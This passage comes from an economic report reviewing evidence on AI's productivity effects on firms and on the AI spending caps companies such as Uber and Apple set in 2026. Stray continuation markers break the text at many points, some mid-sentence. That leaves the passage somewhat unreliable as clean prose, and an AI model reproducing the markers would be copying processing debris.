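Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between the two measures mostly reflects delay. Staff may work faster before the firm earns more, because they spend some of the saved time on experiments and learning, and because customers take time to notice better quality. The argument resembles the one behind the productivity J-curve. One piece of evidence for a delay is that, in each of four broad sectors, the gains executives reported for 2025 are about as large as the implied gains they expected for 2026.

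But the same executives supplied both figures on the same form, so optimism would explain the match equally well. Someone who overrates AI would report a large gain this year and expect the revenue to follow next year. Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge that optimism may affect the answers, and they show that CFOs have forecast their firms' total revenue growth fairly accurately. That record offers limited reassurance, because CFOs can eventually check a total revenue forecast against the accounts, which don't show how much of the revenue came from AI. The programmers who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down misjudged its effect on their own work in the same way.

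It is also possible that the time savings are real but never produce revenue, as with the retailer's idle hours in the earlier example.

The survey's ranges could also account for some of the gap. Suppose AI raises a firm's revenue by 0.8% and lowers its employment by 0.7%. Its output per worker rises by 1.5%, which the researchers code as 3%. But the revenue and employment changes are each under 1%, so the executive ticks "little to no change" for both, and the implied gain is zero. This can't explain the whole gap of 1.2 percentage points, because about 40% of firms would have to fit the pattern, and no more than half reported any gain in output per worker.

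Repeating the survey would help to separate these explanations. If delay is the main one, executives looking back on 2026 should report extra revenue from AI that implies a gain of about 1.8%. If the implied gain is still about 0.6%, optimism or wasted time is the better explanation. For now, 0.6% is the safer estimate of the gain that reached firms' revenue in 2025, although it also depends on what executives believe AI contributed.

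### Small bills and little new capital

The median firm in this group spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $35,000 in 2026. Median planned spending for 2026 was $12,500 among small firms (roughly $357 per employee) and $300,000 among large ones (roughly $258 per employee). The mean across all firms was $8.3m, because a few planned to spend far more than the rest.

When firms spend this little on AI, it can pay for itself without visibly affecting productivity. Take a firm with the sample's median revenue of $46m that spends $35,000 on AI and keeps a tenth of any extra revenue as profit. It breaks even if AI raises its revenue by 0.76%. An executive would report a change that small as "little to no change", so that answer could come from a firm that has earned back its spending or from one that has wasted it. If revenue rose by 1.8% and employment stayed the same, the firm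 would gain about $83,000 in profit before paying for the AI, more than twice the cost.

The survey also shows how little of the expected gain comes from equipment. Baslandze and colleagues used growth accounting to divide the implied gain into two parts:

$$\Delta \ln (Y/L)^{AI} = \alpha\,\Delta \ln (K/L)^{AI} + \Delta \ln A^{AI}$$

The first term is the contribution of extra capital per worker, with $\alpha$ set at 0.2 to 0.4 depending on the sector. The change in capital $K$ comes from executives' answers about the book value of property, equipment and intangible assets. The second term is total factor productivity (TFP). Capital accounted for only about 15% of the gain. A second method, which treated firms' purchases of hardware and custom software as capital, put its share at about 16% for 2025 and 24% for 2026.

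During the computer boom of the 1990s, capital and TFP contributed roughly equally. Firms bought their own computers then, but they now mostly rent AI. Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones. A few technology companies own the data centres, so the capital appears in their accounts rather than in those of the firms that use AI.

The TFP figure reflects more than efficiency. Because it is calculated from revenue, it also rises when a firm raises its prices or outsources work its own staff used to do. It also doesn't deduct the subscription bill, which hardly matters for a firm that spends $35,000 out of $46m but would matter a great deal for the heaviest users of tokens.

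### Which uses of AI went with gains?

Baslandze and colleagues asked firms that had invested in AI how important various motives were, then compared the firms' implied gains. Firms that rated product development as very or extremely important had implied gains 0.8 points higher in 2025 than the other firms, and expected gains 1.2 points higher in 2026. The differences were 0.8 and 1.1 points for firms that gave the same rating to reaching or serving customers. There was no clear difference in either year for cutting labour costs. Improving production efficiency, the motive that firms rated most highly, was associated with a larger expected gain in 2026 but not with a larger implied gain in 2025.

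When large employers are given more weight, firms that wanted to cut labour costs expected an extra 2.2 points in 2026, and the advantage of using AI to reach customers disappeared. So small firms seem to hope for more sales from AI, while large ones also expect savings on staff. Across the whole economy, the answers imply about 500,000 fewer jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4% of employment.

The method favours uses that raise revenue, because it measures productivity as revenue per employee. If the retailer used AI to replace a $200,000 contract with an outside call centre, its profit would rise but its revenue and headcount would not change, so the implied gain would be zero. The survey is therefore weak evidence against cost-cutting uses of AI. The gain to the economy is probably smaller than these answers suggest, because some of the new customers come from competitors.

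Firms that invested in AI in 2025 had an implied gain one point higher than those that didn't. The amount invested mattered less, since investing 10% more was associated with only about 0.01 points of extra gain. Part of the one-point difference may be because better-run firms are more likely to invest, as they were with ERP.

### Nine in ten executives saw no effect

Yotzov and colleagues, whose survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries also supplied figures on adoption, asked about a longer period. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the executives estimated how AI had affected their firms over the past three years. On average, 89% saw no effect on productivity and more than 90% saw none on employment. (Yotzov and colleagues had put both figures at "over 80%" in the February 2026 version, and revised them in March.)

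Averaged over all firms, including those that don't use AI, the productivity gain was 0.29% over three years. It was 0.24–0.29% in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, and 0.49% in Australia. The effect on employment was close to zero. Firms in information and communications reported the largest productivity gain of any British industry, at 0.8%.

The survey has a strong sample. Central banks helped to recruit the executives in three of the four countries, and nobody paid American or British executives to take part, which discourages impostors. But the survey also relies on impressions, and few firms have a comparison group that an executive could use to see what AI had changed.

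Oddly, the American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported a smaller gain over three years than the finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported for 2025 alone. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, and only 9% of American executives saw any effect. Baslandze and colleagues asked about output per worker, and at least a quarter of firms reported a gain. Executives apparently see their staff getting more done without an increase in sales, which again fits either a delay before sales rise or time savings that don't lead to more sales.

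The same executives expected much larger effects over the following three years:

| Country | Expected change in productivity | Expected change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| United Kingdom | +1.9% | −1.4% |
| All four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |

Executives across the four countries expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, which is nearly five times the gain they had seen so far but less than half a percent a year. Their forecasts also imply 0.8% more output. German and Australian firms each expected a productivity gain of 0.9% and a smaller effect on employment than American or British firms did.

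A minority of firms account for most of the forecast 1.4% productivity gain. About 60% of executives expected no effect, 25% expected a gain of less than 5%, and 12% expected a larger one. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small gain as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, so the 12% contribute about 0.9 points of the 1.4. If their gains averaged 15% instead, the overall figure would be about 2.3%. The true average therefore depends heavily on a small share of firms whose expectations the survey measures only roughly.

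Executives became more confident during 2025. British firms raised their three-year productivity forecast from 1.5% early in the year to 1.9% at the end, and their expected job cuts grew from 0.8% to 1.4%. They expected to make about two-thirds of the cuts by hiring fewer people. American employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The executives' forecasts are more informative because executives decide how many people to hire.

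In Tinkoff and colleagues' McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some operating profit. This is consistent with the finding that nine in ten firms saw no effect, because McKinsey's surveys attract large organisations and keen users of AI, and "some" profit may be very little. The answer relies on respondents' impressions as much as the others do, and it gives less information about the size of the gain.

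### What Danish payroll records show

Employers report payroll records for tax, so optimism about AI can't inflate them. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) combined such records with a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers belonged to 11 occupations in which chatbots should be useful, including accountants, software developers, customer support specialists and teachers. They compared how earnings and hours changed after the arrival of ChatGPT for chatbot users and similar non-users, and for workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't.

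A study of 11 occupations in Denmark found that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours up to December 2024, and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. This held for daily users, for people who reported large time savings, and for each occupation. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed people at the same rate as others. Employment of young workers in these occupations had fallen in Denmark, as in the United States, but the workplaces adopting AI were not responsible.

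Chatbots had no effect on pay even though workers used them widely. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own version and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work, 28% did so daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) said they spent the time saved on other tasks. Some of these tasks were new, such as checking what the AI had written or drawing up rules for its use. About 17% of users had taken on new tasks at workplaces with these initiatives, compared with 8% elsewhere.

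Humlum and Vestergaard's findings are evidence that chatbots had not yet cut firms' wage bills, but weaker evidence about whether chatbots were profitable. A firm gains when an employee does more work for the same salary, and payroll data wouldn't show that gain. Humlum and Vestergaard had no records of firms' revenue after 2022, so they couldn't check for it. Their margin of error was also too wide to detect a 0.6% rise in wages, the full amount that the American CFOs' answers imply, so the findings don't rule out the gains that executives report.

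The comparison is also limited because workers and employers chose whether to use chatbots. Comparing changes over time doesn't fully correct for this, since struggling workplaces, for example, may have tried chatbots first.

### American factories lost productivity first

The clearest evidence of an early loss comes from manufacturers' use of AI before ChatGPT. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) links data on factories' use of AI in 2017 and 2021, collected with the US Census Bureau, to records of the factories' performance up to 2022. A typical use might be a camera system that learns to spot faulty products. A related article, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021.

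Factories that used more AI had lower total factor productivity, by 1.33% for each standard deviation of AI use, after controlling for size, other digital technology and many other factors. This is surprising, because one would expect well-run plants to adopt AI first, which would make its effect on productivity look better than it is.

To get closer to cause and effect, McElheran and colleagues used a statistical method that isolates plants whose adoption depended on whether they had people with AI skills. For these plants, the estimated productivity loss was about 44%. Such a plant would produce 56 units from inputs that used to yield 100, and it is hard to believe that many managers would tolerate that for long. McElheran and colleagues don't consider the figure typical of all adopters. It also depends on the assumption that having AI skills affected productivity only through the use of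 AI. The 1.33% estimate is more believable, although it shows only an association. McElheran and colleagues claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve in an earlier abstract of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, but the December 2025 abstract omits that phrase.

The losses seem to have come from real disruption. The factories accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, as we would expect if AI had upset the flow of production. In the standard J-curve model, by contrast, productivity only appears to fall, because statisticians miss the value of new routines and skills. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had served them well, such as lean production. If abandoning those practices caused that part of the loss, a firm could avoid some of it by keeping its good routines while it introduces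 AI.

Firms that used more AI grew faster in later years. Among younger plants, each additional standard deviation of AI use in 2017 was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity by 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%.

These growth figures cover only businesses that survived, so they exclude any that failed partly because of AI. McElheran and colleagues also didn't know the year each plant adopted AI, so they can't show how long the dip lasts. In an investment appraisal, the study is best used as a reason to include a loss of output in the first years of an integration project. It has little relevance to subscriptions, because a chatbot in the accounts department can't interrupt production.

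### What company accounts show

Company accounts include any loss from disruption as well as any gain, but they don't show which firms use AI, so researchers have to infer that from what companies write. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, which found the J-curve in profitability described earlier, took the paragraphs about AI from 510 large American companies' annual reports for 2016–2025. A language model then scored each company's AI use in each year from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business).

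The J-curve is large enough to raise doubts. Outside the technology sector, net profit margins were about 2.7 percentage points lower when companies were integrating AI into particular products or processes than when they had no AI, and 12.6 points higher at the top level of integration. The average margin in the sample was 12%, so deep integration would have roughly doubled a typical company's profits. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached that level, and a few that were thriving for other reasons could account for the gain. In comparisons limited to companies in the same sector and year, the early dip was no longer statistically significant, though the gain at the top level remained.

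Revenue per employee was about 4% lower in the early stages than before adoption, and at the top level it was no higher than before adoption. One explanation is disruption, as in the factories. Another, which the study suggests, is that companies with less productive staff find AI more attractive.

The scores match other data well at the industry level. Sectors with higher scores in 2025 also tended to have larger shares of firms paying for AI in Ramp's data, with a correlation of 0.87. The scores are less convincing for individual companies. Apple scored 1 in every year, which should mean it showed no evidence of using AI. The study takes this as confirmation that Apple lags its peers, but the score may mean only that Apple writes little about AI in its annual reports.

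*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) relies even more heavily on company filings. It examined 809 American banks and estimated that adopting generative AI lowered their return on equity, which is yearly profit as a share of shareholders' capital, by 4.28 percentage points. The estimated drop was 1.29 points at larger banks and 5.17 points at smaller ones. Kikuchi attributes the drop to the cost of integration.

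This result deserves little weight. The study counted a bank as an adopter if its filings mentioned generative AI, which a bank might do to warn shareholders of a risk. Under the study's other method, adopters were more profitable than other banks. High interest rates and several bank failures in the period after ChatGPT's release also hurt some banks much more than others.

### Why single tasks show larger gains

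Experiments have found much larger effects than any of these studies did. Kikuchi cites one in which generative AI made call-centre staff 14% more productive, and another in which it cut the time for professional writing tasks by 37%. Researchers in both experiments compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so the results are better evidence of cause and effect than the survey results.

A large gain on one task can be a small gain for the firm. If the retailer's customer-service staff become 14% more productive, they can do the same work in about 12% fewer hours. If those staff work a tenth of the firm's hours, the saving is 1.2% of the total. If half of the saved time then goes on checking, idle moments and low-value tasks, the firm's gain is 0.6%, the same as the average implied gain for 2025.

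The calculation shows only that the two kinds of result are compatible, but it also suggests that the average can rise only if more of a firm's tasks benefit or the firm makes better use of the time it saves. Better models mainly increase the number of tasks that benefit, while using the time well depends on managers.

### The results by method and date

| Source | Method | Data end in | Effect | Main weakness |
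|---|---|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues | Census surveys linked to factory records | 2022 | TFP 1.33% lower per standard deviation of AI use; faster growth later | Older, industrial AI; adoption dates unknown |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Worker survey linked to payroll records | December 2024 | No effect on earnings or hours; effects above 2% ruled out | No data on revenue or profit |
| *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* | Annual reports and accounts | 2025 | Profit margins lower at first, then higher; no gain in revenue per employee | Few companies at the top level |
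| Kikuchi | Bank filings and accounts | 2025 | Return on equity 4.28 points lower | Counts a mention of AI as adoption |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Survey of executives | January 2026 | Productivity 0.29% higher over three years | Impressions |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Survey of finance chiefs | January 2026 | Productivity 0.6% higher in 2025 (implied) or 1.8% (reported) | Impressions, in broad ranges |
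| Tinkoff and colleagues | Survey by a consultancy | 2026 | 37% credit AI with some operating profit | Unrepresentative; size of gain unclear |

Executives report small gains, while studies based on records find none or an early loss. The executives may be exaggerating, but the two studies with the best records are also the oldest. One covers factory systems from 2021 and earlier, and the other covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. Their results may be lower because the AI was worse or because the firms had used it for less time. The study of S&P 500 companies is the best check on this, since its accounts run to 2025. It still finds no gain in revenue per employee, but its measure of adoption is too rough to rule out either explanation.

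None of the measured effects comes from the AI agents that firms were using by late 2026. Even the most recent surveys of executives ended in January, and their figures for 2026 and later are forecasts. An agent that completes a whole task could save far more time than a chatbot that helps with part of it, so the gains for 2023–2025 may be a poor guide to the next few years. But a firm has to connect an agent to its records and change who checks the work, and the factories' experience suggests that such changes can lower output before they raise it. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year from 2026, which should show whether executives see the gains they predicted.

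## Did the spending limits of 2026 slow AI deployment or redirect it?

AI agents raised firms' bills in 2026 before anyone could measure the agents' effect on productivity. Several large companies overspent within months and then limited how much AI their employees could use. The limits probably slowed spending growth at some of the heaviest users and pushed work towards cheaper models, but there is little sign that they reduced firms' total AI use.

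### Why bills rose while prices fell

A metered bill is a price times a quantity, and the quantity has two parts. If $N$ is the number of tasks a firm gives to AI, $q$ the tokens each task uses and $p$ the price per token, then

$$\text{bill} = N \times q \times p$$

According to Ramp, the average price its customers paid per million tokens fell 41% in 2026, from the year's peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. But tokens per task rose, because an agent reads files, tries a step, checks the result and often tries again. A Gartner analyst cited by CIO Dive, a trade publication, estimates that agents and other complex uses can need three to five times as many tokens per query as earlier models did. A 41% fall in price offsets only a 69% rise in tokens per task, which is much less than a threefold increase.

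The table applies these prices to the retailer from the earlier examples, with hypothetical quantities and an agent that uses four times as many tokens as a chatbot.

| | Tasks a month | Tokens per task | Price per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, March | 100,000 | 10,000 | $1.15 | $1,150 |
| Chatbot, September | 100,000 | 10,000 | $0.68 | $680 |
| Agent, September | 100,000 | 40,000 | $0.68 | $2,720 |
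| Agent, September, with twice the tasks | 200,000 | 40,000 | $0.68 | $5,440 |

Average monthly token spending by Ramp's customers grew 13-fold, according to the company's *Three things ‘experts’ got wrong about AI*. Some people in the industry had expected spending to level off as tokens became nearly free.

Ramp's price is an average over everything its customers buy, so it also falls when they switch to cheaper models. Suppose a firm buys 80% of its tokens at $10 per million and the rest at $2, for an average of $8.40. If it moves to an even split, the average falls 29%, to $6, without any supplier cutting a price. Price cuts and a shift toward cheaper models both happened in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced price cuts in late summer, while the growth in volume came mainly from their cheaper models.

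Many firms also switched from paying per seat to paying per token. Under a flat subscription, a firm pays nothing extra when an employee gives AI ten times as much work. Willison (2026), a programmer, describes in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI while paying each only $100, because both subsidise their plans for individuals. Large companies can no longer buy those plans. If a company's employees all used AI as Willison did, moving from such a plan to per-token pricing would raise its bill tenfold, even if their usage and the price of a token stayed the same.

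Finance departments noticed late. Nicholas Merizzi, a Deloitte consultant, told CIO Dive that the damage was done "before CFOs could even get it on their radar". This is unsurprising if a firm sets its budget once a year and lets managers buy software out of operating spending.

### Uber, Microsoft and Apple

Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information, a technology news site, that the company had used up its 2026 AI budget a few months into the year. The main cause was coding agents, particularly Anthropic's Claude Code. The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* dates the overrun to April. Using up the budget in four months means Uber spent three times as fast as it planned, but this mainly shows that the plan was bad. Willison points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular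 coding agents would become.

Uber then limited every employee to $1,500 a month for each coding agent, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The cap doesn't apply to other kinds of AI. Willison calculates that an engineer who used two agents up to the limit would spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the US. If pay is a fair measure of what their work is worth, the agents would have to make such an engineer about 11% more productive for Uber to break even.

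Few programmers at an ordinary company would get near that limit. Anthropic's documentation, cited in *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), puts the average cost of Claude Code at $150 to $250 a month per developer. Only 10% of users spend more than $30 a day, or about $630 over 21 working days. Uber also approves larger amounts case by case. The cap therefore seems to restrain a minority of very heavy users, although Uber's chief operating officer did say AI costs were getting "harder to justify" (Axios, *AI sticker shock hits corporate America*).

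Microsoft cancelled most of its Claude Code licences, partly because of the cost. Some of its engineers had been spending $500 to $2,000 a month on tokens. But Microsoft also owns GitHub Copilot, a competing product, which gave it another reason to cancel and its engineers an alternative. If they switched to Copilot, Microsoft's use of AI for coding may hardly have changed, even though Anthropic lost business.

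Other large companies set limits around the same time. According to The Next Web, AT&T restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot and Walmart capped the use of its in-house agent. Amazon scrapped an internal ranking of staff by AI use, which its employees had gamed much as Meta's employees had gamed theirs. Databricks, a data software company, kept its engineers' AI budget unlimited.

Bloomberg's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026), which relies on unnamed insiders, reports that in October Apple lowered the daily cap on AI spending for some engineers from $300 to $200. The company was considering as little as $100 for some teams, even as it encouraged employees to use AI more. Even $100 a day is generous, since an engineer who spent that much every working day would spend about $2,100 a month, more than Uber allows for any one tool.

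The cut was also smaller in tokens than in dollars. According to Ramp, the average price of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokens fell from $0.76 to $0.56 per million between late September and late October. At those prices, Apple's old cap of $300 bought about 395 million tokens and its new cap of $200 bought about 357 million, so a one-third cut in dollars was only about a 10% cut in tokens. Apple may pay different prices and use a different mix of models. Falling prices have also loosened Uber's cap without Uber changing it. At Ramp's average prices, $1,500 bought 69% more tokens in September than it would have in March.

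### Caps, cheaper defaults, project budgets and cancellations

A hard cap mostly affects depth of adoption, and only among the heaviest users. Suppose a firm has 100 programmers, of whom 80 use $200 of tokens a month, 15 use $1,000 and five use $6,000. The monthly bill is $61,000. A cap of $1,500 per programmer cuts it by 37%, to $38,500, and 95 of the 100 programmers are unaffected. The firm loses nothing valuable if the other five were leaving agents running to climb a ranking of token use, but they may equally have found the best uses.

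Some of the work that a spending cap stops will move elsewhere. One large American aerospace manufacturer set its limit at $250 a month, and some heavy users spent it in four days. Huang and colleagues found that employees with a Microsoft subscription draft their ideas in Microsoft's free chatbot first, because it doesn't count towards the limit, and save their metered tokens for coding agents. The firm's bill then understates how much AI its staff use.

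Softer limits let a manager decide whether extra spending is worthwhile. A cybersecurity company in Huang and colleagues' sample gives junior staff a guideline of $800 a month and senior staff $1,600 to $4,000. Employees who exceed their guideline discuss it with a manager instead of being cut off. This should preserve more of the valuable use than a hard cap, provided the manager can tell which use is valuable.

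Firms can reduce their AI spending without reducing the work done by changing the default model. A travel technology company that spends just under $10m a year on AI switched the default for all its staff from Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to the cheaper Sonnet, though employees can still choose Opus. Suppose a team does 1,000 tasks a month at $2 each, and a cheaper model would cost $1 a task. If 800 tasks move to the cheaper model, the bill falls from $2,000 to $1,200. If the cheaper model fails on a tenth of those 800 and staff redo them on the expensive one, the bill is $1,360, still 32% less for the same 1,000 finished tasks. The firm could also spend the saving on more tasks, and the cheaper default would then increase deployment.

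Businesses mostly switched to cheaper models from the same suppliers. Ramp found that only 6.4% of businesses that spent on AI used services offering open models, which anyone can download and run, and some of them probably used those services for closed models. The most expensive models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September, which fits reports Ramp had heard of companies making cheaper models the default. However, the most expensive models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5% in October, so the move to cheaper models was not steady.

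Budgeting by project can increase AI use as well as reduce it. At one large American airline, the finance team sets aside a percentage of a project's expected revenue for expenses such as travel and contractors, and tokens now come out of the same budget. If an agent can do $60,000 of a contractor's work for $20,000 of tokens, the project's manager will want to use more AI. A cap per employee would prevent this. But under the airline's rule, a project that brings in no revenue gets no tokens, so the airline may direct AI away from back-office work where it would have been worth the expense. Huang and colleagues found no other company that budgeted this way.

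A spending limit clearly reduces deployment only when a firm cancels a use of AI, and even then the firm may replace that use with another. The aerospace manufacturer turned off Opus and a faster, more expensive mode of Claude because it considered them unnecessary. Its managers also feared that bigger budgets would lead staff to automate things they shouldn't, such as writing emails. Huang and colleagues call this fear naive. The managers have a point if checking an automated email takes as long as writing it, but neither side offers measurements. ESG Dive reports that many business leaders who encouraged employees to use AI tools now want them to use the tools for a narrower range of work.

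### How common and how strict were the limits?

Most of the more than 50 companies that Huang and colleagues contacted had a hard cap on AI spending. The caps ranged from $250 a month at the aerospace manufacturer to about $2,000 at the software companies Workday and Stripe, with no sign of a standard figure. At many of these companies, most employees never came close to the limit.

These conversations are the best account of what firms did, but they are not representative. Some took place at an AI conference run by Databricks, which would attract keen users. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the article, also sells investors a model that estimates AI companies' revenue. The article promotes that model and concludes that budgets posed no material risk to AI spending in the second half of 2026. Its descriptions of particular caps are more useful than this forecast, which nobody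 could test in June.

Cost seems to have limited AI use at only a minority of firms. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) describes a survey in which about 20% of respondents said that operating costs had constrained their use of AI, while 60% planned to invest more in it over the next year. ESG Dive describes a Deloitte survey of finance executives in 26 countries, in which 35% planned no change to how they managed AI costs because they expected the costs to stay modest. But Deloitte ran that survey in the spring, when many of the large bills were still new.

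Firms that do set limits may struggle to enforce them. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) found that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if costs went over the approved limit. Three months earlier, Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026) found that cost uncertainty was one of finance chiefs' greatest concerns about AI. O'Bannon (2026), in *CFOs Cite AI Cost-Governance Gaps in Survey*, concludes that controlling the cost of AI projects is now a difficulty, as well as deciding which ones to fund.

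A delay of several days matters more for agents than for most purchases. Suppose the retailer approves $30,000 a month for an agent, and a fault makes it spend $10,000 a day. The agent will reach the limit after three days, and if staff need another week to stop it, the retailer will have spent $100,000. Axios reports that one company spent half a billion dollars in a month because it hadn't limited its employees' use of Claude. That story comes from a consultant who didn't name the client, so it deserves some scepticism.

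Deloitte's finding is consistent with the reports of hard caps. Software can cut off an employee immediately at $1,500. Pausing all AI use is much harder, because a firm may buy it from several suppliers, through several departments and inside other products. If an agent answers customers, the firm may also have to find staff to do that work before it can stop the agent. So an approved firm-wide budget is probably a weaker constraint than a cap on each person.

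### Did spending and adoption slow down?

In September 2026, Ramp reported signs of a slowdown. The share of its customers paying for AI was growing more slowly. Among the top 1% of paying firms, median spending per employee had dropped by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp's possible explanations were that engineers take holidays in August, prices had fallen and companies were moving to cheaper models.

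The drop was mostly due to late bills. Ramp's upward revision of August's figure, described earlier, left it 7% above July's rather than 10% below. Ramp had already revised July's figure in the same way, from about $7,400 to $7,976. It had therefore compared a revised July with an unrevised August, which makes almost any month look like a downturn. Comparing the first estimate for each month gives a fall of only about 3%.

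Spending per employee at the top has kept rising since, but its growth slowed in the months when companies were setting limits. *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that spending had reached $7,500, more than double January's level. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) puts it at about $10,200 in October, up 9% in a month. That is only 36% above the June figure. *美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, says October's level was about three times January's, which implies around $3,400 in January.

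Even this series might not show the effect of a cap, because the top 1% is not a fixed group. When a company sharply cuts its spending, it drops out, and one that hasn't cut back takes its place. The median could therefore rise even if every company with a cap had reduced its spending.

Total spending, however, rose by only 1.65% in October. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms. If spending at all of these businesses had risen by 9%, that alone should have raised the total by about 7%. One explanation is that some of the largest customers held their spending flat or cut it, while the typical firm in the top 1%, which may be a small start-up, kept increasing its spending. We would expect this if the caps at big companies were working, but Ramp doesn't publish the firm-level figures that would confirm it.

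The number of firms using AI doesn't show whether the limits slowed deployment or redirected it, because a firm that limits each employee to $1,500 of AI spending still counts as an adopter. The slowdown in adoption was also brief. The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI rose by about 0.7 percentage points in September and one point in October. October's gain matched the monthly average for the year to September. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* had reported an earlier stall, at 45% in November 2025, and growth resumed after that too.

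### What AI companies' revenue can show

If the limits had cut business use deeply, they should have hurt AI companies' revenue. Huang and colleagues expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's metered sales to keep growing at the same pace. In October, Ramp's customers increased their token spending by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. At those rates, spending would grow by 28% and 6% in a year, which is very slow for companies whose sales had been multiplying. These figures count against the forecast, but they cover only one month and only businesses on Ramp.

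AI vendors' revenue is a poor measure of deployment because it depends mostly on a few heavy users and can fall when prices do. It also includes sales to consumers, new customers and buyers abroad, so it could keep growing while American firms used less AI.

### Smaller bills don't mean less use

Token counts measure use separately from price. Ramp found that token spending rose by 8.9% between the week ending 25 September and the week ending 23 October, while the number of tokens rose by 37.1%, so the average price per token fell by about 21%. The data cover customers that use Ramp's product for managing token spending. These firms presumably care about costs more than most, but their use still grew quickly.

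More tokens don't necessarily mean more work. If a 37% rise in token use comes entirely from agents using more tokens per task, the number of tasks hasn't changed. Token use will grow at firms that switch from chatbots to agents, even if their staff get no more done. Token counts are good evidence that use didn't collapse, but they don't measure how much useful deployment grew.

The clearest sign of redirection is the shift in spending between departments. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, but they were spending less than at their summer peak, even though they were using more AI. Customer service and support rose from 0.8% of the total in June to 13.3% in October. Support teams must have spent far more than before, because if their spending had stayed the same, the total would have had to fall by 94% to produce that increase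 in share. A few large roll-outs of customer-service chatbots could account for much of the extra spending.

Spending caps may have contributed to the change, since Uber's cap and several others apply to coding. But cheaper tokens would also have lowered engineering bills, and customer service might have grown as fast without any caps. Kharazian notes that cheaper, faster models suit customer service. If so, suppliers could earn less revenue per task on a growing share of deployment.

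Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use among businesses on Ramp fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday's share of token use would move towards one-seventh, or 14.3%. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

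Firms may have kept their weekend agents running even though Sunday's share of use fell. Sunday use still grew in absolute terms if weekly use rose by more than 56% over the period, which seems likely given how fast token counts were rising in the autumn. Agents may also do less on weekends because they have less work then, for instance if they answer queries from other businesses or review code that programmers have just written. Still, the pattern suggests that most of the growth came from working days, when a cap on each employee has the most effect.

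### How much AI would firms have used without limits?

None of these figures has a comparison group. Suppose a company's token use rises by 30% in the six months after it sets a cap. Without the cap, use might have risen by 80%, or by the same 30% because hardly anyone reached the limit.

Comparing companies with and without caps would not solve the problem, because firms tend to set caps when use is growing fast, which could even make caps appear to increase use. The companies without limits also vary. Huang and colleagues found that some had seen enough extra output to justify the spending, while others, including many banks and asset managers, gave their staff so little access to AI that cost wasn't a concern. The timing of the limits doesn't help much either, since many arrived within months of price cuts, new models and the summer holidays.

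A company could measure the effect of its own cap by lowering it for randomly chosen teams and comparing how much work they finish with what other teams finish. It could also check its records of spending per employee without running an experiment. If a $1,500 monthly cap is restricting spending, an unusual number of employees will end the month just under $1,500. If almost everyone is well below it, the cap has changed very little. Uber and Apple could easily check this, but the public reports give only the size of their caps.

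## Why do firms deploy AI without proof that it pays?

Firms deployed AI, often without a convincing business case, before the spending caps of 2026 limited how much of it employees could use. Some feared their competitors or wanted to please investors. At others, employees started using AI without asking, or managers cut jobs first and relied on AI to do the work.

### Fear of falling behind

Suppose two similar retailers are each considering an AI system that costs $0.3m a year. The system saves them no money, but it answers customers faster. If only one retailer buys it, customers worth $0.5m a year in profit switch to that retailer. If both buy it, no customers switch. The table shows the change in each retailer's yearly profit.

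| | B doesn't adopt | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't adopt | A: $0, B: $0 | A: −$0.5m, B: +$0.2m |
| A adopts | A: +$0.2m, B: −$0.5m | A: −$0.3m, B: −$0.3m |

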